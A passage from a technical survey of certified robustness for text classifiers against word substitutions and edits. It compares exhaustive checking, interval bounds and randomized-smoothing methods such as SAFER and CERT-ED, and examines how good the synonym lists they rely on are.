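*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) applies a similar count to LSTMs. The method keeps a separate interval for the network's memory for each combination of edits made so far. If two variants have reached the same point in the text with the same edits used, it merges their intervals, so that [1, 2] and [10, 12] become [1, 12]. The merged interval contains values that neither variant produces, but merging keeps the number of steps proportional to the length of the text when the budgets are fixed. The edits can include deletions and insertions as well as one-for-one swaps.

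### Checking every variant

A computer can run the classifier on every sentence in a set of 5,136, so bounds are unnecessary. If the label is always right, this proves robustness over the whole set, and the method works for any classifier, however deep. Checking the whole SST test set with three swaps takes at most 9.4 million runs, and far fewer in practice because most sentences have fewer variants than the maximum.

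Huang and colleagues used this exhaustive check to compare ordinary training, data augmentation and IBP training with adversarial training. Their adversarial training adds variants found by HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to estimate which swap raises the loss most. Their IBP loss resembles that of Jia and colleagues, with the weight of the worst case rising from zero to 0.75.

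They also tested classifiers that read text character by character, on SST and on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into four topics. In these tests, the edits are typing errors that replace a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. The table gives the percentage of test texts labelled correctly when unchanged, under the HotFlip attack, and for every variant in the set.

| Edits allowed | Training | Unaltered (%) | HotFlip (%) | Every variant (%) |
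|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| SST, 3 synonyms | Augmentation | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| SST, 3 synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| SST, 3 synonyms | IBP | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| SST, 3 typos | Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| SST, 3 typos | Augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| SST, 3 typos | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| SST, 3 typos | IBP | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
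| AG News, 2 typos | Ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| AG News, 2 typos | Augmentation | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| AG News, 2 typos | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AG News, 2 typos | IBP | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

For synonyms, IBP training gives the highest exhaustive accuracy, but it beats adversarial training by only 1.9 points, or about 35 sentences, and its accuracy on unaltered sentences is 3.3 points lower. The set of allowed substitutions is so small that certified training has little room to improve robustness. HotFlip overestimates robust accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points.

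With larger sets, a classifier can withstand an attack on many more sentences than it withstands every variant on. On SST, where a sentence can have up to 1,436,026 variants with three typos, the adversarially trained classifier withstood HotFlip on 74.9% of sentences but every variant on only 25.8%. With IBP training, the two figures are the same. The gap after adversarial training is only 3.9 points on AG News, where texts have up to 260,282 variants with two typos, so size is not the only factor. Two typos probably matter less in a long article than three do in a single sentence.

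Exhaustive checking also works for edits that change the length of the text, which the simplex cannot represent. Zhang and colleagues (2020) allowed up to two synonym swaps, two deletions of common words such as "the" and two word duplications in each SST sentence. A classifier trained against HotFlip labelled 69.0% of sentences correctly under HotFlip attack, but exhaustive checking found that it labelled every variant correctly for only 51.0%. HotFlip's estimate of robustness is therefore much less accurate for this larger set of edits than for synonym swaps alone, where it is nearly accurate.

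The number of variants grows quickly with the number of swaps, which limits exhaustive checking. On SST, Huang and colleagues could check every variant for up to five synonym swaps or up to three typos. IBP needs two passes through the network however many swaps are allowed, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper.

### Synonyms with similar input vectors

An exhaustive check gives the exact share of sentences on which a classifier is robust, so it can show whether certificates are missing because the classifier is not robust or because the bounds are too loose. With ordinary training, the classifier is robust on 69.8% of SST sentences with three swaps, but IBP failed to verify most examples for classifiers trained this way, so most of the shortfall came from the bounds. On the typo task, when the classifier was trained with IBP, IBP verified nearly as many sentences as the exhaustive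 check did.

Huang and colleagues tested whether distant synonym vectors were the cause by giving the classifier counter-fitted vectors as input instead of GloVe. Jia and colleagues had used counter-fitted vectors only to make their synonym lists, but Huang and colleagues took their lists from PPDB. Changing the input vectors keeps the set of allowed sentences the same but moves the points that represent them closer together. If every synonym is half as far from the original word, every interval after the first layer is half as wide, as long as the layer's weights stay the same.

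The change raised the share of examples that IBP could verify by up to 33.2% (evidently percentage points, given how few it had verified before), with the largest gain for ordinary training and one swap. Exhaustive accuracy also improved, so the new vectors made the classifier itself more robust as well as tightening the bounds. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell slightly.

This improvement is partly circular. Counter-fitting pulls together synonym pairs from PPDB, and the allowed swaps also come from PPDB, so counter-fitting had probably already moved many of the tested pairs closer. This is desirable when a pair is correct, but a wrong pair makes words with different meanings harder to tell apart, as with the retrained vectors of Wang and colleagues, and the resulting insensitivity counts as robustness in the certificate.

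### Reading the swaps that change the label

When an exhaustive check fails, it identifies a sentence that the classifier gets wrong, which a failed bound usually doesn't do. A person can then read the sentence and judge whether it belongs in the set. Huang and colleagues print two word-level failures that HotFlip had missed.

The first review praises "the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides". When "gives" replaced "provides", the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative. The new sentence is slightly awkward, since "give" usually calls for a recipient, but it means the same, so the negative answer is a real error.

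The second review says that a film has a nice concept but "fails loudly in execution". Replacing "loudly" with "aloud" changed the classifier's answer from negative to positive. The swap does not preserve the meaning, because "loudly" is figurative here and means "conspicuously", while "aloud" normally means "audibly", as in reading aloud. "Fails aloud" is also unidiomatic. But the sentence still says that the film fails, so the correct label is still negative and the classifier is wrong again. Whether the swap belongs in the set depends on whether the set is meant to preserve the meaning or only the label.

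Both swaps pass the part-of-speech filter, because "provides" and "gives" are the same verb form and "loudly" and "aloud" are both adverbs. The filter checks grammatical category, not sense, and it can still let through ungrammatical swaps. Zhang and colleagues (2020) allowed only the closest PPDB synonym with a matching part of speech, yet one of their variants turns "a dream cast of solid female talent" into "a dreaming casting of solid female talent".

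With ordinary training and three swaps, the classifier labels about 273 of the 1,821 test sentences (15.0%) correctly as written but wrongly in at least one variant. Someone could read one failing variant of each in a few hours and separate the classifier's errors from faults in the lists. This would miss swaps that change the correct label but not the classifier's answer, because the exhaustive check counts them as successes. Finding those swaps requires reading the set itself. Single swaps are the natural place to start, since each sentence has at most 48 and all larger variants combine them, although two swaps that are fine separately can still clash.

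This kind of inspection requires access to the lists. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* used Huang and colleagues' limit on swaps but built its synonym lists with Jia and colleagues' method, because the original list did not appear to be publicly available.

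## Certifying large models by voting over random edits

Interval bounds are too loose to use on a network as deep as BERT, and checking every variant of a text is feasible only when the perturbation set is small. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the network's outputs. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the majority label. If someone changes the text slightly, most of the random copies could just as well have come from the original, so the vote can shift only slightly. If the majority is large enough, no change in the perturbation set can alter the label.

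Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) applied this idea to synonym lists in *SAFER* and say they were the first to certify a BERT classifier with useful accuracy.

### How SAFER turns votes into a proof

SAFER keeps two lists for each word. The synonym list contains the swaps that the certificate covers, namely all words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original in a counter-fitted vector space. The sampling list supplies random replacements for the vote. To fill it, the method follows chains of synonyms outward from the word and keeps the 100 nearest words that it reaches, or all of them if there are fewer. Certification then takes five steps:

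1. Replace each word with a random entry from its sampling list, which includes the word itself. All entries are equally likely.
2. Classify the result. Repeat this 5,000 times and record each label's share of the votes.
3. For each word, compare its sampling list with the sampling list of each of its synonyms, and record the smallest overlap as a share of the list.
4. Multiply the overlaps of all words in the text and subtract the product from 1. The result is q.
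5. Certify the text if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than 2q, plus an allowance for sampling error.

Suppose that only "funny", "film" and "recommend" have synonyms in "A funny film, and I highly recommend it", and that their smallest overlaps are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.96. The product is 0.82, so at least 82% of the random copies of this review could equally have come from any allowed rewording of it. In the worst case, the other 18% all voted for the correct label, and the copies that replace them all vote for the runner-up. The correct label's vote share then falls by 0.18 and the runner-up's rises by 0.18, so the original lead has to be more than 0.36. Ye and colleagues prove that these limits are the tightest possible when only the classifier's vote shares are known.

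Even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 1, so the product of the overlaps must be above one half. If 69 words each had an overlap of 0.99, the product would be too small. SAFER nevertheless certifies most IMDB reviews, which average over 200 words, so most overlaps must be almost exactly 1. This happens when a word has no synonyms, and also when its chains reach fewer than 100 words, because all the words in such a group share one sampling list. Swapping words within the group then has no effect on the vote, just as if they all had the same vector. In larger groups, each word keeps only its 100 nearest neighbours, so the lists differ and swapping words that lie far apart can still change the vote.

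The 5,000 votes only estimate the true shares. To allow for this, the lead must exceed 2q by a further

2 √( (ln(1/δ) + ln k) / 2n ),

where n is the number of votes, k the number of labels and δ the accepted error rate. With two labels and an error rate of 1%, the allowance is 0.046, so the example needs at least 3,512 of the 5,000 votes. The 1% is the chance that unlucky sampling certifies a text on which the vote is not robust. It does not mean that 1% of the rewordings may change the label. However, the proof concerns the exact vote shares. If a rewording leaves only a narrow majority, a fresh vote with a limited number of copies can still go wrong by chance.

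### What voting gains and what it costs

The five steps use only the classifier's predictions, so they work for any architecture, including models that take characters or word fragments as input. On IMDB, SAFER certified 81.16% of reviews with a CNN, 82.03% with a character-level CNN and 87.35% with BERT. In the same tests, Jia and colleagues' interval method certified 79.74% with a CNN. On Amazon reviews, which have five labels, SAFER certified 24.92% and the interval method 14.00%. An ordinary BERT classifier labelled 91% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, but 20.1% under a synonym attack.

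The guarantee belongs to the vote and not to BERT itself, so anyone who wants it has to run BERT many times for every text. Voting can also lower accuracy on unaltered text, depending on the length of the sampling lists. Ye and colleagues measured this for the CNN on IMDB:

| Maximum words per sampling list | Correct on unaltered reviews (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 |
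| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

Longer lists overlap more, which makes the vote easier to certify, but random replacements from them also obscure more of the text's meaning. With 1,000 words per list, the vote misclassifies a third of the reviews but is robust on nearly all the others.

The random edits also affect meaning. In an example from the paper, "An old story for young girls" becomes "An aged tale for boyish ladies". SAFER trains the classifier to give such a copy the original label, even though the copy is outside the certified set. This may partly explain Chen and colleagues' finding that models trained with SAFER were more likely to miss antonym swaps.

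### Noise on vectors and word order

CISS, the system of Zhao and colleagues, certifies synonym lists without sampling any words. A shallow network first turns the text into a vector, and interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the greatest distance D by which any allowed rewording could move that vector. The system then adds random Gaussian noise to the vector many times, and a deep network votes on the noisy versions. By a standard result on Gaussian smoothing, the vote cannot change as long as the vector moves by no more than

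R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the size of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1 and shares of 95% and 5%, R is 1.64. CISS certifies the text if D is at most R.

Training adds a penalty whenever D comes too close to R, so the shallow network learns to keep synonyms close together. The intervals can widen over only a few layers, however deep the voting network is. The certificate still covers only one-for-one swaps from fixed synonym lists.

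Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended smoothing to four operations, each with its own kind of noise:

- **Substitution.** The noise replaces words with synonyms and favours the closest ones. The radius limits the sum of the synonyms' ranks, so one swap to a fourth-closest synonym uses as much of the budget as four swaps to the closest.
- **Reordering.** The noise shuffles words within random groups. The radius limits the total number of places by which words move.
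- **Insertion.** The noise shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors. There are two radii, one for movement and one for the change in the vectors.
- **Deletion.** The noise shuffles the text and blanks out random words. One radius again limits movement, and the other limits the number of blanked words.

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% for Text-CRS in tests with an LSTM and BERT on AG News, Amazon and IMDB. But its insertion and deletion certificates don't cover every insertion or deletion. To delete the first word of a ten-word text, Text-CRS blanks it out and moves the blank to the end. The blank moves nine places and the other nine words move one place each, a total of 18 places. The movement radius cannot exceed the length of the input, which is 10 here, so the certificate cannot cover this deletion.

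*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) shows that for a text of more than two words that fills the whole input, Text-CRS cannot guarantee robustness to the deletion of a single arbitrary word. Deletions near the end can still fall within the radius, because fewer words have to move, and so can deletions in a short text followed by padding. Insertions face a further obstacle because the reported radius for changes in the word vectors was smaller than the greatest distance between two of them, so it did not cover every word that someone might insert.

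### Sets defined by edit distance

CERT-ED's certified set contains every text within edit distance r of the original, meaning every text that can be made from it with at most r single-word insertions, deletions or substitutions. It uses no synonym lists, so any word may replace any other.

The random noise consists only of deletions. Each word drops out with a fixed probability p, typically 80% to 95%, and the classifier votes on what remains. This is enough because two texts that differ in r words become identical once those words have dropped out. For r substitutions, the probability of this is p^r, which takes the place of SAFER's product of overlaps. The vote is robust to r substitutions if the lead is at least

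2 (1 − p^r),

and Huang and colleagues prove that the same condition covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. They use 1,000 copies to find the majority label and 4,000 more to estimate the lead, with an error rate of 5%.

Since the lead cannot exceed 1, p^r must be at least one half. The largest possible radius is therefore 3 when p is 80% and 6 when p is 90%. A higher rate allows a larger radius but leaves less text to classify. At 90%, the eight-word review of the funny film keeps less than one word on average, and 43% of its copies are empty. A 230-word review keeps about 23 words, so its verdict is often still recognisable.

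With RoBERTa and a deletion rate of 90%, CERT-ED labelled 88.26% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 93.47% without voting. The median certified radius was 2. On SpamAssassin, a set of emails labelled as spam or legitimate, accuracy fell only from 98.02% to 97.81%, and the median radius was 6, the highest possible at that rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that voting lowers accuracy more on film reviews because a single word such as "not" can decide a review's sentiment. Certification took about 3.3 seconds per review on an A100 graphics processor, several hundred times as long as the interval method of Jia and colleagues, which was run on a far smaller network.

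Voting also helps beyond the certified radius. Under TextFooler, a synonym attack that may change more words than the certificate covers, RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB was 8.0% without voting and 54.0% with CERT-ED. The 54.0% is not guaranteed, and it may be too high because the tests counted attacks that ran out of time as failures.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. A text of n words loses a share

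max( p_min, 1 − k/n )

of its words on average. For IMDB, with a minimum rate p_min of 90% and k = 23, a 100-word review keeps about 10 words, as before, but a 1,000-word review keeps 23 instead of 100. The proof becomes harder, because inserting a word changes the length and therefore the deletion rate for the whole text. The resulting bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and the length of their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. An algorithm can therefore check every combination of numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions, instead of every text. A variant, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group.

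The table gives accuracy on unaltered text, followed by the mean certified radius, where a text that the vote misclassifies counts as 0. All systems use RoBERTa. CERT-ED deletes 90% of words, which is also AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate. LUN contains reliable and unreliable news articles, and the Yelp reviews have five possible labels.

| Dataset | No voting | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
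| Yelp | 69.25% | 58.57%, 0.75 | 56.98%, 0.99 | 56.22%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.48% | 88.26%, 2.35 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 88.06%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02% | 97.81%, 5.03 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 96.93%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.16% | 98.20%, 4.94 | 97.88%, 5.65 | 95.09%, 10.69 |

Adapting the rate more than doubles the mean radius for emails and news articles but lowers accuracy by one to three points compared with CERT-ED. For film reviews, the mean radius increases by about half an edit.

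### One deleted "not"

An edit-distance set covers changes in length that no synonym list can express, but it ignores meaning. Deleting "not" from "I do not recommend it" is a single edit, so a certificate of radius 1 for this sentence would prove that the classifier gives the same label to "I do recommend it".

Increasing the radius makes this worse before it brings in many real paraphrases. "A dull film, and I hardly recommend it" is two edits away from "A funny film, and I highly recommend it", while the paraphrase "Go and see it, it's hilarious" is seven edits away, so any radius that covers the paraphrase also covers the opposite verdict. A radius of 7 would also be hard to reach, because it requires a deletion rate of at least 91%, which leaves an average of three quarters of a word from the original eight.

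How much this matters depends on the task and the length of the text. One missing "not" rarely reverses the verdict of a review several hundred words long, and it hardly ever turns spam into legitimate mail. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction between sentiment, which can depend on one adjective, and fake news, where the evidence is usually spread over the whole article. The *AdaptDel* paper describes edit distance as only a syntactic stand-in for similarity of meaning. For spam and fake news, where attackers may insert or delete anything, a set that ignores meaning can help, as long as a few edits cannot change the correct label.

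### Filtering the votes by meaning

*CluCERT* applies voting to large language models that are available only through a paid interface, and tries to keep the random copies close to the original in meaning. It works as follows:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the system keeps only a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. The system hides a random selection of the remaining words and replaces them with synonyms from WordNet, neighbours in a vector space and specialised word lists. It makes 1,000 copies in this way.
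3. A BERT model turns each copy into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors. The system discards all copies outside the largest group, on the assumption that copies with the right meaning lie close together.
4. The large language model labels the remaining copies, and the majority label wins.

If s of the n words stay visible in each copy and someone changes d words of the input, the chance that at least one changed word is visible is

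Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. The certified radius is the largest d for which the lead exceeds 2γΔ. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to capture how often a visible change affects the answer.

The tests used GPT-3.5 and 2,000 examples from each dataset. GSM8K is a collection of mathematical word problems. RanMASK hides random words without replacing them, while SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill the gaps. Both methods received the same shortened inputs as CluCERT.

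| Mean radius | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without the filter | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT is also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because it looks up synonyms instead of asking a language model for them.

The filter changes which copies vote, but the certificate is still supposed to cover every way of changing up to d words of the shortened input, whatever the new words mean. The filter is designed to preserve meaning, but it increases d by making the votes more uniform, so the certificate is supposed to cover more edits that change the meaning.

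The problem is clearest in the GSM8K result. A radius of 1 on a math question would mean that the model gives the same answer after any single word changes, including a number the answer depends on. A model that can solve the question should change its answer when that number changes. The replacement words in the random copies are mostly synonyms, so the votes can agree even if the model would respond correctly to a different number.

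The proof also has gaps. It assumes that two inputs yield the same copy whenever all the words that differ between them are hidden. This is true if the hidden words stay blank, but CluCERT replaces each one with a synonym. "Highly" might become "extremely" where "hardly" becomes "barely", so the copies still differ. In addition, the bound is proved only for the vote before filtering.

The factor γ is another weak point because the system sets it to roughly the winning label's vote share, which assumes independence. Suppose there are two labels, three of ten words stay visible, and someone changes one word. Δ is then 0.3. If the winning label gets 75% of the votes, its lead is 0.5. The lead must exceed 2γΔ, which is 0.6 if γ is 1, so the input fails. If γ is 0.75, the threshold falls to 0.45 and the input passes. The published radii are therefore better read as estimates of stability under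 synonym swaps than as certificates over arbitrary word changes.

### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The main results for large models cover very different sets:

| System | Changes covered | Data and model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Any number of listed synonym swaps | IMDB, BERT | 87.35% certified |
| CISS | Any number of listed synonym swaps | IMDB, BERT | 76.45% certified |
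| Text-CRS | Four operations, each with its own radius | Three datasets, LSTM and BERT | 81.7% certified on average |
| CERT-ED | Any 2 word edits | IMDB, RoBERTa | At least 50% certified |
| CERT-ED | Any 6 word edits | SpamAssassin, RoBERTa | At least 50% certified |
| AdaptDel+ | Any word edits up to the radius | SpamAssassin, RoBERTa | Mean radius 12.35 |

The two CERT-ED percentages follow from the median radii, since at least half of the texts reach the median.

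Even the first two rows are not comparable, although both concern synonym swaps on IMDB. SAFER's apparent 10.9-point lead over CISS could come entirely from differences in synonym lists and training. Both papers also tested the interval method of Jia and colleagues, each with its own synonym lists, and that method certified 79.74% in the SAFER paper and 68.60% in the CISS paper, a gap of 11.1 points.

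Radii are also hard to compare, because a radius of two can mean two substitutions, two places of movement or a summed synonym rank of two. To compare CERT-ED with RanMASK, which covers only substitutions, Huang and colleagues counted the texts inside each certificate. The median CERT-ED certificate for an IMDB review contains at least 10^14.5 texts, and the median RanMASK certificate contains 10^14.0.

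This count is useful for comparing two sets that both allow arbitrary words, but it does not measure how many real rewordings a set covers. The synonym sets of Jia and colleagues are typically far larger than CERT-ED's, yet they contain no text with an added or missing word. CERT-ED's sets contain every such text within two edits of the original, most of them nonsense, but no text with three words replaced by perfect synonyms.

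## What the synonym lists contain

The certificates described so far take their synonym lists as given. Most of what is known about the contents of these lists comes from studies of attacks, which use the same dictionaries and word vectors. The findings are mostly negative, but attacks use the lists differently from certified systems, so the numbers do not apply unchanged to certification.

### Synonyms of the wrong sense

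The PWWS attack replaces words with their WordNet synonyms and applies no further check on meaning. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 of its swaps in 4,140 AG News articles whose altered versions had fooled a BERT classifier. For each swap, they used a program to determine the sense of the original word in its sentence and check whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. Only 20.2% of the replacements were. Another 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

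To avoid picking convenient examples, Chiang and Lee printed the first and last successful attacks in the collection. In the first, the headline "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". In the last, which described a scientist's analysis of a politician's blood, "blood" became "lineage".

The 75.4% is a rough estimate. An appendix to the paper sorts the same swaps slightly differently, with 16.2% in the right sense and 73.2% in another. A larger uncertainty comes from how the program picks a word's sense. It uses a method built into the language-processing library NLTK, which chooses the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the sentence. This method often chooses the wrong sense, so a good swap can count as a mismatch. WordNet also divides meanings very finely, so a synonym from a neighbouring sense sometimes fits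 the sentence.

These figures do not apply directly to the main certified lists. Jia et al. and Ye et al. took theirs from counter-fitted vectors, and Huang et al. used PPDB. CluCERT uses WordNet, but only to make the random copies used in its vote, and it relies on its clustering step to handle wrong senses. Word senses do not affect what its certificate covers.

Synonym lists built from a word's neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, rather than from WordNet, can still mix its senses, because the word has the same vector in every sentence.

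### Thirty neighbours of a word

Chiang and Lee also examined counter-fitted vectors. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News articles, found the 30 nearest neighbours of each, and sorted them with WordNet:

| Relation to the original word | Average number among 30 neighbours |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
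| None of these | 27.22 |

Counter-fitting kept antonyms out of the lists, but about four in five of the synonyms belong to another sense of the word, nearly the same proportion as in the PWWS swaps.

The last row is harder to interpret because nobody rated those words. Chiang and Lee treat them as mostly unusable, reasoning that a word that is not even a WordNet synonym is unlikely to preserve the meaning. This test is too strict for some words. WordNet lists "costly" and "pricey" as similar to "expensive" but not in the same synonym set, so both would fall into the last row even though they are among the best neighbours of "expensive".

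Many other entries are plainly wrong. The neighbours of "private" include "soldier" and "deprived", those of "sets" include "gambling" and "toys", and those of "team" include "appliance" and "computers". Several of these errors probably come from PPDB, which pairs English words that share a translation. The French "privé" means both "private" and "deprived", and "jeu", which also appears among the neighbours of "sets", can mean a game or a set. The Spanish "equipo" can mean a team or a piece of equipment.

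The lists used for certification also contain such pairs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers with the lists of Jia and colleagues in *Double Perturbation*. One of their examples replaces a film director's "career" with "quarry", two words that both translate to "carrière" in French.

### What readers made of the swaps

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether altered reviews still meant the same as the originals. For each combination of attack and dataset, they picked 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier and showed each one beside its original to ten crowd workers. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Ratings averaged 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the attack of Alzantot and colleagues, both below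 4 ("agree").

In Alzantot and colleagues' test, most labels still matched the original, but the test asked only about sentiment. The wording of the question also matters. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how similar two texts are tend to give high scores just because most of the words are the same.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) collected human ratings of individual word swaps. For each of four attacks, ten people rated 100 word pairs without context, and five people rated another 100 pairs shown in a window of 11 words. They rated their agreement that the swap preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

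| Attack | Source of the replacements | Average without context | Average in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to predict which words fit in a given position. The low ratings are unsurprising, because a word can fit and still change the meaning. For example, "dull" fits in most places where "funny" does.

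Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many altered texts contain only acceptable swaps, treating swaps as independent. For TextFooler, 24% of swaps were acceptable, so 6% of texts with two swaps and 1.4% of texts with three would be valid. Averaging over the number of swaps each attack makes, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's texts and about 1% of BAE's would be valid, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

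They consider this estimate generous, since people are probably less willing to accept several changes at once. But the independence assumption can also make the estimate too low. Some words have no good replacement, so bad swaps may cluster in certain texts and leave more of the other texts without any.

In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) reached a similar but milder conclusion about reviews and tweets labelled for hate speech or offensive language. Five annotators rated each pair of texts, and up to 70% of the attack's examples had to be discarded because the meaning had changed.

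### From attacks to certified lists

An attack searches for word swaps that change the classifier's answer, and a swap that changes the text's meaning is more likely to succeed. Successful swaps therefore change the meaning more often than swaps drawn at random from the same lists.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran the attack of Alzantot and colleagues, as modified by Jia and colleagues, on 170 IMDB film reviews. People then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. The original sentiment survived in 86% of the reviews that fooled the classifier and 98% of those that did not, even though the failed attempts had replaced about twice as many words.

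Because of this selection, attack results overstate the share of a list that is wrong. This matters less for certification, because a certificate also covers the sentences an attack would pick, so a single bad entry can do harm however good the rest of the list is.

Certified lists are also shorter and stricter than those of most attacks. Their thresholds look different because some limit distance and others cosine similarity, but for vectors of length 1 the squared distance is

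‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

so either kind of limit can be converted into the other. The limit of 0.5 that Alzantot and colleagues set, and that Jia and colleagues took over, applies to the squared distance and corresponds to a cosine of 0.75.

| Lists | Most neighbours per word | Lowest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 | 0.5 |
| Alzantot and colleagues, Jia and colleagues | 8 | 0.75 |
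| SAFER | No limit | 0.8 |
| Stricter TextFooler of Morris and colleagues | 50 | 0.9 |

Morris and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.9 after asking people whether one word could generally replace another without changing the meaning of a sentence. The average answer was "agree" at about this similarity. By that standard, the certified lists are still too permissive.

The 0.9 threshold also shows what stricter lists would contain. Chiang and Lee sorted the swaps that both versions of TextFooler had made against BERT on AG News:

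| Relation to the original word | TextFooler | Stricter TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Synonym in another sense | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Another form of the same word | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| None of these | 90.9% | 42.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from inflections and derived forms, such as "marketed" for "market". Chiang and Lee count these as invalid because they usually make a sentence ungrammatical. These substitutions are mostly harmless in a certificate, since a classifier should give the ungrammatical sentence the same label as the original. But they add little coverage of the ways people reword things.

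The thresholds of certified lists lie between those of these two versions, and their contents probably fall between the two as well. A rough calculation supports this. On average, only 2.78 of a word's 30 neighbours are WordNet synonyms or forms of the same word, so even if all of them were among the nearest eight, about five of the eight would be neither. Some of those five would be good substitutes, like "costly", and the lists for words with fewer than eight neighbours above the threshold may contain a larger share of good substitutes.

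Stricter lists also make certification seem less necessary. With the 0.9 threshold, a stricter check on sentence similarity and a grammar checker, ratings of meaning rose to about 4. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word threshold, success on Yelp rose back to 74.6%. Ordinary BERT is therefore fairly robust to the swaps that people accept, at least under this attack. Certified training may give up some accuracy to gain robustness to swaps that people would reject.

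Hauser and colleagues found that raters accepted swaps more often as cosine similarity rose, but the raters also accepted some swaps well below 0.9. A list with a 0.9 threshold omits those swaps, so a certificate based on it doesn't cover them.

### Labels survive more often than meanings

A sentiment classifier only needs swaps to preserve the sentiment, and on this measure the lists do much better.

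*Double Perturbation* contains the most direct test of a certified list. Zhang and colleagues alter a test sentence slightly, without trying to preserve its meaning, until they find a natural-sounding sentence in which replacing one word with a synonym from the list changes the classifier's answer. One test sentence compares a film to a bad school production of "Grease". After they replace "Grease" with "musicals", replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" changes the answer of a classifier trained for robustness.

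For a convolutional network trained with the interval method of Jia and colleagues, the search succeeded for 96.0% of test sentences, usually changing only one or two words before the final swap. Training on such lists had therefore not taught the network to treat the listed pairs as interchangeable in general. This result does not contradict any certificate, because the altered sentence is a new input.

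Zhang and colleagues then took 100 successful cases and had three people rate the sentiment of each sentence before and after the swap. The swap left the sentiment unchanged in 85% of the original test sentences and in 71% of the altered sentences, where it had changed the classifier's answer. The classifier may therefore have been right to change its answer in up to 29% of the altered sentences.

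Both figures probably understate how often a listed swap preserves sentiment. For each sentence, the search chose the available pair of words whose classifier scores differed most. Zhang and colleagues also counted two sentences as different whenever the typical rating of either was neutral, so a lukewarm sentence could fail the test even if the swap did not change its sentiment. However, each test involved only one swap, while the certificates of Jia and colleagues allow every listed word to change.

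Mozes and colleagues allowed many swaps per text and still found that 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserved the text's sentiment. They left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating, which raises the figure. Their reviews were also much longer than the single sentences in *Double Perturbation*, so other words could still convey the sentiment after a bad swap. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and the raters still gave the text the most negative score possible.

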